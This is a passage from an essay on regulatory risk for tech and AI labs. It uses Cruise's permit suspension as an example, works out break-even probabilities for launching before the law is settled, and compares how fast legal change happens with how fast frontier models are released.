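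California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars weren't safe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the department, Cruise met with officials the day after the crash but didn't show them the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging.

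Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. A year later it admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

State and federal fines came to only about $2 million, so a founder who looked only at fines would have seen almost no risk. The permit was worth far more, and keeping it depended on officials believing what Cruise told them. The suspension was only one reason the business failed, as General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. But Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, kept its permits under the same California rules.

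A frontier lab that needs officials' approval to release a model is in a similar position. It can survive an honest disagreement about the rules much more easily than officials deciding that it hid something.

### When does launching early pay?

Suppose the law is unclear, and a firm can either wait five months for a ruling or launch now. Launching now earns an extra $40 million a month, or $200 million in total. If the authorities later enforce the rule against the firm, it will lose $1 billion. The firm breaks even when

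p × $1 billion = $200 million,

where p is the chance of enforcement. This gives a p of 20%. If the firm thinks enforcement is less likely than that, launching early makes money on average.

The break-even chance of enforcement depends on how much the firm would lose and when. If enforcement also forces the firm to give up the $200 million, the break-even chance falls to about 17%. If instead the firm won't have to pay for four years and could earn 10% a year on the money, it rises to about 29%. Slow courts therefore encourage firms to take risks, especially firms that are growing fast.

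The calculation also leaves out lost trust and new rules. Suppose enforcement leads suspicious officials to delay each of the firm's next three launches by two months, and prompts legislators to pass a stricter rule that delays ten later launches at each of five labs by a month. If each month of delay costs a lab $40 million, the break-even chance falls sharply.

| Costs counted | Total cost if the rule is enforced | Break-even chance of enforcement |
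|---|---|---|
| The penalty alone | $1 billion | 20% |
| Plus the firm's next three delays | $1.24 billion | 16% |
| Plus the firm's own delays under the stricter rule | $1.64 billion | 12% |
| Plus the other four labs' delays | $3.24 billion | 6% |

A selfish firm would stop at 12%, because its rivals bear the remaining $1.6 billion. That is one reason a careful lab should want its rivals to obey the law.

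Harm to the public happens whether or not anyone enforces the rule. If launching early causes $100 million of harm to other people, the net gain falls from $200 million to $100 million, and the break-even chance of enforcement in the last row falls to 3%. If the harm exceeds $200 million, the launch is a bad idea even with no chance of enforcement.

A founder also can't know the chance of enforcement precisely, and this sort of calculation doesn't justify knowingly breaking the law. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors who knowingly cause a company to break the law breach their duty to it, even if the company profits.

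### Can a rule change before the next model?

The table compares how long some legal changes took with Anthropic's pace of about one flagship every 63 days.

| Legal change | Time taken | Flagship releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Hours | 0 |
| From the authors' suit against Anthropic to the fair-use ruling | 10 months | 5 |
| Federal Express's campaign to deregulate air cargo, 1976 to 1977 | About a year | 6 |
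| From the introduction of SB 1047 to SB 53 taking effect | 23 months | 11 |
| From the adoption of the GDPR to its enforcement | 25 months | 12 |

Barry and Pollman consider the Federal Express campaign very fast for an effort to change federal law, and it needed luck. The company's largest competitor switched sides, and the head of the agency that regulated Federal Express was an ally. Even so, a lab releasing models at Anthropic's pace would have launched about six flagship models in the time it took to change the law.

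A rule that takes two years to amend is fixed for a model due in four months. The founder should comply, or hold the model back from places where the firm can't. Lobbying won't help that model, although it could help one due in three years. The same rule is changeable for a data center that will operate for a decade, or for a start-up deciding which business to enter.

Rules can tighten much faster than they loosen, because officials can use emergency powers to restrict a model but rarely to exempt one. So for the next model, preparing for a stricter rule is more useful than hoping for a looser one. Suppose a firm could spend $5 million on customer identity checks that would reduce the time an order like the one against Fable 5 shuts out most users from 19 days to three. At $40 million in sales a month, the 16 days saved are worth about $21 million. The checks pay for themselves if the chance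 of such an order is above about 23%, and that threshold is lower if they would protect several models.

Officials can also change how they enforce a rule without amending it, as Virginia did for Uber within 48 hours. But the next official can reverse that decision just as quickly. A founder can reasonably rely on such a reprieve to launch a product, but not to build a ten-year data center.
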